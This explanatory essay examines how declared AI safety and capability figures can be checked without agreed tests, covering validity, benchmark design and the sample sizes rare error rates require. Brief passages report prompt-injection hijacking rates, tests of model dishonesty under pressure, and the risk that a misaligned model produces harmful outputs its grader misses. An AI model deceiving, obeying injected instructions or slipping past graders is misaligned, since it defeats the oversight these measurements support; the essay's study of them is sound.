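# Checking Declared Safety and Capability Figures for AI Models When No Test Is Agreed

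## What a declared specification is, and what is missing without an agreed test

A declared specification is a published statement of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, will do or will not do, given as a number or with a stated threshold. Developers of large AI models publish these statements mostly in system cards, also called model cards, and in safety frameworks. A system card accompanies a new model and gives its test results. A safety framework is a policy that sets out the precautions a developer must take before releasing a model that reaches a given threshold of dangerous capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found recurring parts, such as a schedule for testing and a procedure for revising the policy, but also substantial differences between companies.

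No accepted test procedure exists for most of the properties that developers declare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that without technical standards, outside assessors design their tests differently and their results are hard to compare. A reader of a system card therefore often has no agreed way to check the numbers in it.

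### What developers declare

The simplest kind of declaration is an error rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model Astra caused unintended outcomes at an overall rate of 3.0% in simulated office tasks such as email and purchasing. Some firms claim far lower rates. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software summarises hospital records, for example, advertised fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" (a seriously false statement presented as fact) per 100,000.

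A capability threshold is the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and developers often describe it in words. For example, OpenAI classed Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

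Developers also promise behaviour. xAI (2025), the maker of the Grok models, promised in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework to train its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. It also said it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate stayed below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark (a published set of test questions) that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. For restricted questions on biology and chemistry, it set a limit of fewer than 1 answer per 20 questions.

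The version of the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June includes no benchmark or numerical limit. It still includes a promise to decline criminal requests, so outsiders now have that promise to check instead of the two earlier figures.

### The parts of an assay

Drug regulation provides an example of a complete specification. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Q6A Specifications* (2000), its guidance for new medicines, defines a specification as a list of tests, references to the procedures for carrying them out, and acceptance criteria. A drug conforms if it meets the criteria when tested by the listed procedures. The manufacturer proposes and justifies the specification, and the regulator approves it. A limit without a test procedure would not be a specification in this sense.

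The procedure is an assay, which is a fixed, written test that measures a named property and gives a number another tester can reproduce. An assay for an AI model has seven parts.

- Target property: what the declaration is about, such as "long-range autonomy" or "severe hallucination". Testers often cannot measure it directly and use a proxy, something measurable that they test in its place. Questions about practical virology, for example, stand in for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
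- Sample of inputs: the requests or tasks that the tester gives the model, with the rule for choosing them.
- Fixed conditions: the model version, its settings and the harness, which is the software around the model during a test that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The conditions also cover elicitation, the effort that testers make to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training.
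- Grader: the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success or an error.
- Scoring rule: the arithmetic that turns the grader's decisions into one figure. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, Astra scores 68.2 before an adjustment for length and 64.7 after it. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters.
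- Stated precision: how far the figure could move if someone ran the test again. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same tester repeats the same test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different testers run it with their own equipment.
- Acceptance limit: the value that separates a pass from a failure.

xAI's limit of 1 in 20 supplies an acceptance limit and little else. It refers to an internal set of questions that the company developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the framework contains neither the questions nor the rule for grading the answers. The MASK pass mark gives an outsider more to work with, because the benchmark is public. The framework still leaves open which settings and instructions the model should have during the test.

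### Evaluation, verification and audit

The terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" are often used interchangeably, but they describe different work. Evaluation means running tests on a model to learn what it can do or tends to do, and it doesn't require a declaration. Verification starts from a declaration and checks whether the evidence supports it. An audit examines whether the organisation followed its own procedures, kept the records it should have and met its legal duties. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction by excluding wider auditing and regulatory compliance from its account of outside assessments.

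To check xAI's limit on restricted questions, an evaluator puts the questions to the model and counts the answers, a verifier compares the count with 1 in 20, and an auditor finds out whether xAI ran the test before release and acted on the result. Some of the auditor's work needs no access to the model. For example, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier framework with the same limits, noted that the company had not said whether it met the 1-in-20 limit. It also found that xAI had set aside the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, arguing that few people would use it as a general assistant, although the pass mark contained no such exception.

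A related legal term is substantiation, the evidence that a company must hold for a claim when it makes the claim. If a company publishes a figure without that evidence, a later test by somebody else may show that the figure was right, but the figure was still unsubstantiated at publication.

### An invented declaration, worked through

The difficulty with a bare number is much older than AI. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming considered a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". It is unclear whether the figure is by weight and, if so, at what humidity, and whether it applies to this blanket or to the average over a month's production. It is also unclear whether the label would be true if the bottom half were wool and the top half something else. The label has no definite meaning until someone settles how to choose the samples, how to analyse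 them and how much variation to allow. An earlier paper, *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management of Statistical Surveys and Experiments* (1961), quotes Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control, for the general principle that a sentence has definite scientific meaning only if measurement could, at least in theory, show it to be true or false.

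Suppose a developer declares that its model gives "fewer than 1 harmful answer per 10,000 requests". Suppose also that 1 request in 1,000 asks for harmful help, that the model with its safety filter gives that help 5% of the time, and that all its other answers are harmless. Each later row of the table differs from the top row in one choice about how to read the declaration. The model is the same in every row, and all the numbers are invented.

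| Reading of the declaration | Calculation | Harmful answers per 10,000 | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, filter on, one attempt, perfect grader | 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Only requests that seek harmful help | 0.05 | 500 | No |
| Filter off, so that the model helps in 20% of those cases | 0.001 × 0.20 | 2 | No |
| Up to 15 independent attempts count as one request | 0.001 × (1 − 0.95¹⁵) | 5.4 | No |
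| Grader wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000 | 0.5 + 10 | 10.5 | No |
| "Harmful" also covers wrong drug doses, which occur 3 times per 10,000 requests | 0.5 + 3 | 3.5 | No |

The figures in the table range from 0.5 to 500, though all of them were honestly reported and correctly counted. The developer can defend the top row and a critic any of the others, but the declaration gives no basis for choosing between them.

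Each of these choices also arises in published figures. OpenAI built its main safety tests for Astra from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". This is a sensible way to find faults, but it doesn't estimate how often users meet them. Ordinary traffic also changes over time. Deming distinguished studies that describe an existing stock of items from studies that guide action on future output, and pointed out that for the second kind, even a complete count of last week's product is inconclusive. A developer could grade every request from September and still not know the error rate for the following spring, when users may ask for different things.

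The harness can matter as much as the model. OpenAI tested each model on simulated office tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. With the policy, the rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times Astra's with the policy, which is the default for users.

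Attempts matter because models do not answer the same way every time. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported putting the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, several models answered correctly on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, but on other days said 2022. An attacker can exploit that variation by trying again. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, estimated an 8.5% success rate for hijacking Astra with instructions hidden in files and web pages when the attacker had 15 attempts per scenario. In OpenAI's own test of such attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, counted query by query. The two tests used different attacks and different counting methods, so the figures do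 not contradict each other, but a developer could quote either as a measure of the model's resistance.

OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores from older system cards with new ones. When errors are rare, a small fault in the grader is enough to produce far more false alarms than real cases, as in the table, which has 10 false alarms against half a real case. The definition of harm is also unsettled. xAI's 2025 framework allowed its models to answer some otherwise restricted requests if the information was already easy to find, such as through an internet search, but another grader might count the same answers as harmful. Even after a developer has fixed all five choices, a checker needs tens of thousands of graded requests to confirm a rate this low.

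### Three questions that a check must keep apart

A full test procedure would make the declaration either true or false, but it would not settle whether this model really produced the resulting figure, whether the figure measures the property named in the declaration, or whether that property serves the purpose of the rule.

Records and reruns can show whether the model produced the figure, and an honest mistake is enough to mean that it did not. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Outside testers may also receive a slightly different model from the one released. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company gave outside evaluators "an early version of the checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved state of a model). Their findings apply to the released model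 only to the extent that the two behave alike. Rerunning a developer's tests, which the Frontier Model Forum calls replication testing, may require a nearly identical model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. The Forum concedes that these are often difficult to obtain.

Testers can replicate a figure perfectly even when the test measures the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim based on it. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), separates criteria, which a tester can measure directly, from constructs, which are abstract. Accuracy in arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. High accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but gives very little support to the claim that it is intelligent.

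Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (November 2026) reported that the model was the least likely to hallucinate, based on its leading score of 54 on an index that runs from −100 to +100. The index covers both what a model knows and how often it makes things up, so a model could lead it by knowing more, without having the lowest rate of hallucination. The Forum's methodology review is meant to catch problems of this kind by examining a test's design, but it cannot catch errors in running the test, so approving the design does not confirm the figure.

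Passing a test shows even less about whether a rule serves its purpose. xAI included its MASK pass mark under the risk of losing control of a model, reasoning that a tendency to deceive may heighten that risk. The critic of its earlier framework replied, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers never intended, with disastrous results. xAI's reasoning is plausible, but the framework offers no measurement that connects a MASK score with loss of control, and a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check such rules, notes that confirming a model scores below a set value does not establish whether the rule addresses the concern behind it, which requires a separate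 analysis.

The invented declaration has the same gap. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could stay below 1 harmful answer per 10,000 and still give almost 10,000 harmful answers daily. That number might be tolerable if "harmful" means insulting, but it would be alarming if it means giving workable instructions for a nerve agent.

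## Measurement theory and the difficulty of defining the target

Most of the words developers use for safety are as open to interpretation as "harmful" in the invented declaration. A tester can count refusals, false statements and finished tasks, but has to infer from those counts whether a model is "safe", "deceptive" or "autonomous".

Calling a model safe partly involves judging what counts as harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 knows more and writes more coherently, but someone could still judge it worse because it can produce weapon designs that GPT-2 cannot.

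"Deceptive" describes why a model made a statement as well as whether the statement is false. A model that gives a false answer may be trying to mislead the user, but it may also be mistaken, repeating something from its training data, following an instruction to play a part, or agreeing with the user to please them (sycophancy). Under the rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a study of this kind gets the top rating for validity only if it distinguishes the property it measures from similar ones, such as strategic deception from sycophancy, and addresses other explanations such as memorisation.

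Whether a model counts as "autonomous" depends on the task and on how much help it gets. An agent that can work alone on software for a day may still fail to book a train ticket. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) points out that when one system is better at some tasks and worse at others, a single scale of capability may not exist. Terms such as "long-range autonomy", which appears in OpenAI's safety framework, have the same problem.

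### From an idea to a number

Political scientists have faced the same difficulty. Robert Adcock and David Collier argued that their colleagues paid too little attention to whether measurements reflected the concepts behind them, and proposed a framework that *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) takes up about twenty years later. Wallach, Desai and colleagues describe its four levels in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024). A background concept is the loose set of meanings people attach to a word. A systematized concept is an explicit definition. The instrument is the set of tasks, instructions and graders, and the measurements are the individual results, which testers then combine into a score.

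According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers tend to go from the background concept to the instrument with little or no definition of the concept. In a typical case, they ask online workers to label a model's outputs as stereotyping or not, without first defining stereotyping.

Two careful testers could reach different refusal figures for the same model, even though refusal of harmful requests looks like one of the easier safety properties to measure, since a model either helps or declines. HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, shows how this could happen. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the HarmBench results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard.

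The testers could disagree about the concept before they write any questions. Stewart and colleagues treat refusal as a tendency that the model itself acquires in training. Another tester may only want to know whether harmful help reaches the user, and would count an answer blocked by a separate filter as a refusal. Both definitions are reasonable, but they lead to different tests. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that outward safety, which filters can provide, may create a false sense of security.

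Testers also have to decide what counts as a harmful request. Of the 398 HarmBench items in the analysis, 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. One tester would include them because reproducing such text can expose a developer to harm. Another would leave them out because, as Stewart and colleagues argue, the result depends mostly on what the model memorised in training and only slightly on whether it recognises a request as harmful.

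The testers also have to choose tasks. Another 199 items are direct requests, and the remaining 99 place the request inside a longer scenario. A tester interested in casual misuse might use only the direct requests, while one worried about disguised requests would want the scenarios, and perhaps conversations in which the user builds up to the request over several turns.

The testers could give different scores to identical answers. HELM Safety has two language models grade each answer on a five-point rubric and averages their grades. Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both models gave it full marks, and they acknowledge that a different cut-off might reveal differences that theirs discards. HarmBench has its own grading program, which might have produced different results. Finally, someone has to decide how to combine the items. The refusal rates in this table are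 invented, but the numbers of items come from the HarmBench analysis.

| Items | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (199) | 90% | 75% |
| Requests inside a scenario (99) | 80% | 70% |
| Copyright requests (100) | 30% | 90% |
| All 398 items | 72% | 78% |
| Without copyright (298 items) | 87% | 73% |

Model B refuses more if the tester includes copyright, but Model A refuses much more if the tester leaves it out. A developer could truthfully advertise either model as refusing more.

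### Testing whether a score measures one thing

A single refusal score is easiest to interpret if one tendency lies behind all the answers. Stewart and colleagues tested this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates models with a strong tendency from models with a weak one. The formula allows for items of very different difficulty. If one tendency explains the answers, one θ per model should be enough to predict which items it passes.

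The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest and scored each version's predictions of the hidden results by log-loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong predictions. The best version with a single tendency had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with separate but related tendencies for direct, scenario and copyright requests had a log-loss of 0.258 and did better in all five random splits of the data. Copyright requests account for much of the gap but not all of it, because two tendencies still predicted better than one on the other items alone, with a log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293.

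Combining different kinds of request in one score can also distort comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they scored the three kinds of request separately and matched models on those scores, the groups differed on only one. This suggests that some apparent differences between developers come from adding up unlike requests, although the narrower matching may also have hidden real differences. The sample included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, many of them related.

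The result is fairly strong evidence against reading this version of the HarmBench score as a measure of one refusal tendency. It doesn't establish how many tendencies there are, because a version with seven, one for each subject area, predicted about as well as the version with three. The leaderboard's other refusal tests offer little help because models pass 92% to 94% of the items on average, so the tests hardly distinguish one model from another.

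### One score, a narrow claim and a broad claim

As the calculator example showed, a score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The Stanford HAI policy brief containing this example can be summarized in three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

If a model solves nearly every problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, its score supports the claim that it can solve problems of that kind. The score does not support the broader claim that the model has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, which according to Stanford HAI also takes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). The broader claim may still be true, but it would need other evidence, such as the model's work on unsolved problems.

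A better benchmark would not remove this difficulty. Stanford HAI regards GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, as a respected test, but objects to using GPQA scores as proof of general reasoning. Safety scores are limited in the same way. A HarmBench score of 95% would support the claim that a model refused 95% of those requests under those conditions, according to those graders, but the claim that the model is safe would need far more evidence.

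*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sorts the further evidence into types. Content validity concerns how much of the subject a test covers. A refusal test made up only of requests about drugs, for example, would leave out most of it. Criterion validity requires the score to correlate with an outside sign of the property, which for refusal might be the number of confirmed cases of misuse after release. A score should also correlate with tests of related properties (convergent evidence) but not with tests of unrelated ones (discriminant evidence). Discriminant evidence matters because, as Yu and colleagues note, a safety score may mostly reflect a model's general capability.

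Researchers disagree about how much validity requires. Stewart and colleagues adopt a strict theory from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in results. Operationalism is the opposite extreme, which Perrier describes as the view that a capability is nothing more than what a given procedure measures. It makes a declaration easy to check, since the test can no longer measure the wrong thing, but customers then learn nothing from the declaration beyond the test result. If a developer defined refusal as the HarmBench score, its customers would learn only how the model performed on HarmBench and would have to work out for themselves what that means for their own users.

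### What the review of 210 benchmarks found

The gap between tests and claims is common in published safety benchmarks. In a review first published in January 2026, Yu and colleagues examined 210 of them. They searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming" (simulated attacks), and read the abstracts to find English-language papers that introduced a safety benchmark. They classified the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing at about 160, and they continued to 210 to confirm this. One researcher classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

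This is a good way to find recurring weaknesses, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. Their definition of safety also covers fairness and privacy, so the percentages may not hold for tests of dangerous capabilities. A search of published papers also misses the tests that developers don't publish.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 (68%) rely on isolated single-turn interactions, in which the model receives one request and gives one answer. Many harms depend on more context. Whether a remark is hate speech, for instance, can depend on who is speaking to whom. *AI Deception* (2025) cautions that single-turn tests may miss deceptive behaviour that is more likely to surface over a longer interaction. A single-turn test can support a claim about direct requests, but it is weak evidence about an agent that works for hours with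 a user's files.

Yu and colleagues also criticise what they call a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which a set of prompts stands in for an abstract idea such as safety, and a numerical score stands in for the model's behaviour on those prompts. Each substitution can lose part of the original idea. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily face half as much harm, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm. Only 79 benchmarks (38%) base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for doing so.

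As a partial remedy, the review multiplies the share of test requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism, which look like similar results. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, however, sexual content was about seven times as common. The estimated exposure is therefore about 115 per 10,000 queries for sexual content and 12 for violence or extremism. (These figures come from the review's appendix. A table in its main text attaches the refusal rates and results to the wrong categories, as a quick multiplication confirms.)

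The method connects the score to something users experience, but it leaves out severity. It also assumes that a model responds to real requests as it does to test prompts, and that one collection of conversations resembles the traffic of other services.

### The case for a metrology of AI

Several researchers want to develop a metrology, or science of measurement, for AI. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities developed from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, says that current methods of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It says they are also often weak on validity, especially for abstract properties such as deception. It argues that better metrology would make comparisons between systems more reliable, locate capability thresholds more precisely and reduce the need for large safety margins.

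Evaluators who call for a "science of evals" argue similarly that companies may soon have to delay a profitable model because of a test result, and that they will contest results that rest on loose methods. Their favourite comparison is aviation, which took decades to get from experimental flights to enforceable standards backed by statistics. The comparison is limited, because engineers can use a few variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, to describe most of the conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas the inputs to a language model vary in far more ways.

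A metrologist would first ask for the measurand, the exact quantity someone intends to measure. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) takes this term from the international vocabulary of metrology and applies it to medical AI. For the invented declaration, the measurand might be "harmful answers, under a written definition, per 10,000 requests of ordinary traffic with the filter on". A measurand this specific would have ruled out most of the conflicting readings.

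The type of scale determines what people may do with the number. Perrier applies the four types that the psychologist S. S. Stevens described in 1946:

- A nominal scale only sorts things into classes, such as types of model architecture.
- An ordinal scale ranks them, as a leaderboard does, without indicating how far apart they are.
- An interval scale gives meaning to differences, but its zero is arbitrary. A capability score from item response theory might qualify.
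- A ratio scale has a true zero. Examples are training time and energy use.

Suppose two models score 60 and 30 on an interval scale. Adding 100 to every score loses no information and turns these into 160 and 130, so it makes no sense to call the first model twice as capable. Arithmetic on severity grades can mislead in a similar way. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues used expert judgement to convert grades of 0 to 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Ten cases of grade 1 equal one case of grade 3 under these weights, whereas adding the raw grades would make three cases enough.

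In an uncertainty statement, a developer would report how far its figure might be wrong and why. If it reported 1.2 harmful answers per 10,000, give or take 0.9, and attributed most of the uncertainty to its grader, readers would know that the model might or might not meet a limit of 1 per 10,000, and that the developer should improve the grader before collecting more requests. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the standard caution that repeating a measurement can reduce random error but not systematic bias. For example, a grader that mistakes sarcasm for threats will keep making that mistake however many answers it grades.

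The usual defence against bias is calibration, which compares an instrument with a reference standard. Traceability is an unbroken chain of such comparisons back to a recognised standard. A thermometer's chain ends at a physical reference point, such as the freezing point of water, while an AI grader's usually ends at a person's opinion. In the mental-health benchmark, the grading model agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, and most disagreements arose where the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words.

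Perrier's paper only outlines a metrology and measures no system, and *The Singapore Consensus* treats metrology as an open area of research. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, an attack prompt written for one model may fail on another that is just as easy to attack in a different way.

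### Which properties can be measured

Some properties already fit this scheme well. In others, the counting is straightforward but somebody has to make a decision before it can begin.

| Property | What a tester can count or read off | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used in training | Kilowatt-hours on a calibrated meter | Which equipment and training runs to include |
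| Accuracy in arithmetic | Correct answers to a stated set of problems | The range of problems |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Refusals under fixed conditions | Which requests are harmful and how to combine different kinds |
| Autonomy | Tasks finished without help | The tasks, the tools and what counts as help |
| Deceptiveness | False statements, and how they vary with the situation | Which causes of a false statement amount to deception |
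| Safety | Harmful outcomes in a stated setting | Which harms matter, how much and to whom |

Energy use comes closest to ideal measurement because it has a unit, a true zero and calibrated instruments. Accuracy and refusal rates also have a true zero, but they apply only to the stated questions and conditions. Autonomy can be measured in the same limited way if the declaration specifies the tasks and tools. Deceptiveness is harder to measure because the tester must infer a cause from its effects, and it is harder still to check a claim that a model lacks any such property.

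A model's safety depends on its setting as well as its measured behaviour. In the mental-health benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate responses to scenarios about suicide attempts at the same rate, 12.5%. But Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential burden of harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because they assumed that it reached 59% of the teenagers concerned and Claude reached 3%. These estimates are rough illustrations and do not count actual injuries. A parent choosing between the two models would care about the rate, while a public health agency would have good reason to look at the total.

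Better instruments can't settle the value judgements. Yu and colleagues point to evidence that demographic groups differ systematically in how harmful they find the same scenario, and averaging their ratings would hide the disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus* calls disagreement over how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but notes that institutions handle such conflicts in accepted ways, such as voting. Speed limits work this way. A legislature chooses the limit by weighing safety against convenience, and the police can then measure a car's speed without revisiting that choice. A developer can do the same on a smaller scale by publishing its definition of harm and saying whose judgement it reflects. Critics who reject the definition can still check whether the model meets it.

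## How many trials it takes to check a declared rate

Once a developer has defined what counts as an error, someone has to grade enough outputs to check the declared rate. The number needed depends mostly on how rare the developer says errors are. For example, to support Pieces Technologies' figure of fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 outputs, a tester would need to grade about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations.

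### The rule of three

Suppose every output has the same probability p of containing an error, independently of the others. The probability that n outputs contain no error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who finds no errors can't conclude that p is zero, but can rule out large values of p, because they would almost certainly have produced an error. By convention, the tester rules out every value that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value is the 95% upper bound:

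(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. This result is called the rule of three. An error-free run of 100 outputs puts the error rate below about 3%, a run of 30,000 puts it below 1 in 10,000, and a run of 300,000 puts it below 1 in 100,000.

Dividing errors by outputs gives a rate of zero after any run with no errors, whether it had 10 outputs or 10 million. The standard margin-of-error formula then gives a margin of zero too. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a warning from reliability engineering that the zero estimate is inadequate for anyone who wants to avoid risk. It also cites emergency-medicine researchers who recommend exact calculations or the rule of three, because the standard formula fails when events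 are rare or absent.

If the tester finds one error, the bound is the value of p at which the test would produce at most one error 5% of the time. If λ is the expected number of errors, np, this condition is approximately e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 4.74. A limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 474,000 outputs. The table extends the calculation and shows how often a truthful developer would pass each test.

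| Errors allowed | Outputs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 200,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 1,944,000 | 82% | over 99% |

A model that makes half as many errors as its developer declared would still fail the smallest test 78% of the time. One error in 300,000 outputs therefore leaves the declared rate unconfirmed but doesn't refute it. The tester needs nearly 2 million outputs to give a model this accurate a good chance of passing.

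The tester must also choose a row before starting. Suppose a tester plans for 300,000 outputs, finds one error and then continues to 474,000, hoping to find no more. A model exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise its chances.

### Refuting a claim is cheaper than confirming one

It can take far fewer trials to reject a false claim. Suppose a company says its product is right 98% of the time and the true figure is 53%. (Both numbers come from a US enforcement case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text.) On a test of 20 items, the product would get about 11 right on average. A product with 98% accuracy would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10 billion tests. Rejecting the claim after three or more wrong answers would catch the 53% product more than 99.9% of the time and wrongly reject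 a 98% product less than 1% of the time.

A short run of outputs can also refute a very low declared rate if the rate is badly wrong. If the declared rate is 1 in 100,000 and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 outputs has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If the declared rate were accurate, a run of that length would contain an error only 3% of the time. An outsider with a modest budget can therefore catch a declared rate that is too low by a factor of 100, but confirming an accurate one takes at least 100 times as many outputs.

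### Errors by the grader

These calculations assume that the grader never makes a mistake. A grader with the false-alarm rate in the invented declaration, 1 in 1,000, would raise about 300 false alarms over 300,000 outputs. A model exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000 would make about 3 real errors in the same run, so only about 1% of the flagged outputs would be real errors.

Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't help much, because the actual number typically varies by about 17 either way by chance, which is enough to hide a difference of 3. Even a tester who knew the false-alarm rate exactly would need about 27 million outputs before the number of real errors from a model at the limit matched the usual 95% margin for chance variation.

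Having experts re-examine only the 300 or so flagged outputs is more practical. Grading all 300,000 at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's working time. But this second review can't recover errors that the first grader missed. If the grader catches 80% of real errors, the tester needs 375,000 clean outputs instead of 300,000. Measuring that 80% requires a collection of known errors. If the model rarely makes errors, the tester may have to write them by hand, and these may be easier to spot than real ones.

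*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used language models as graders and lists the graders' mistakes as a possible source of error. It adds that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that the grader fails to recognise. The missed errors would then not be a random sample, and a catch rate measured on ordinary errors would be too high.

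### Repeated use

A low error rate per answer can still mean a high chance of an error over many answers. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 answers is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or 63%. After 30,000 answers it reaches 95%.

Angell and colleagues tested five small models with published weights on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most probable next word. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request and counted the requests with at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, and Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A test with one answer per request would have missed most of these failures and the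 difference between the Llama and Qwen models.

Some of the increase could come from grader errors. With 10,000 answers per request, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag 63% of requests. But the grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its false-alarm rate on that model was probably no higher than about 1 in 50,000. If the rate was similar for Llama and Qwen, false alarms can't explain most of their increase.

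### What engineers concluded in 1993

The argument that testing can't establish extremely low failure rates comes from work on safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would need about 114 years to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli also calculated that, to be this reliable, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second could fail on only about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵.

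Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from the observer's prior belief and update it with the evidence. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

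A program that has run without failure has a 50% chance of running as long again without failure. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure. A shorter test is enough only if the observer already had strong reasons to trust the program.

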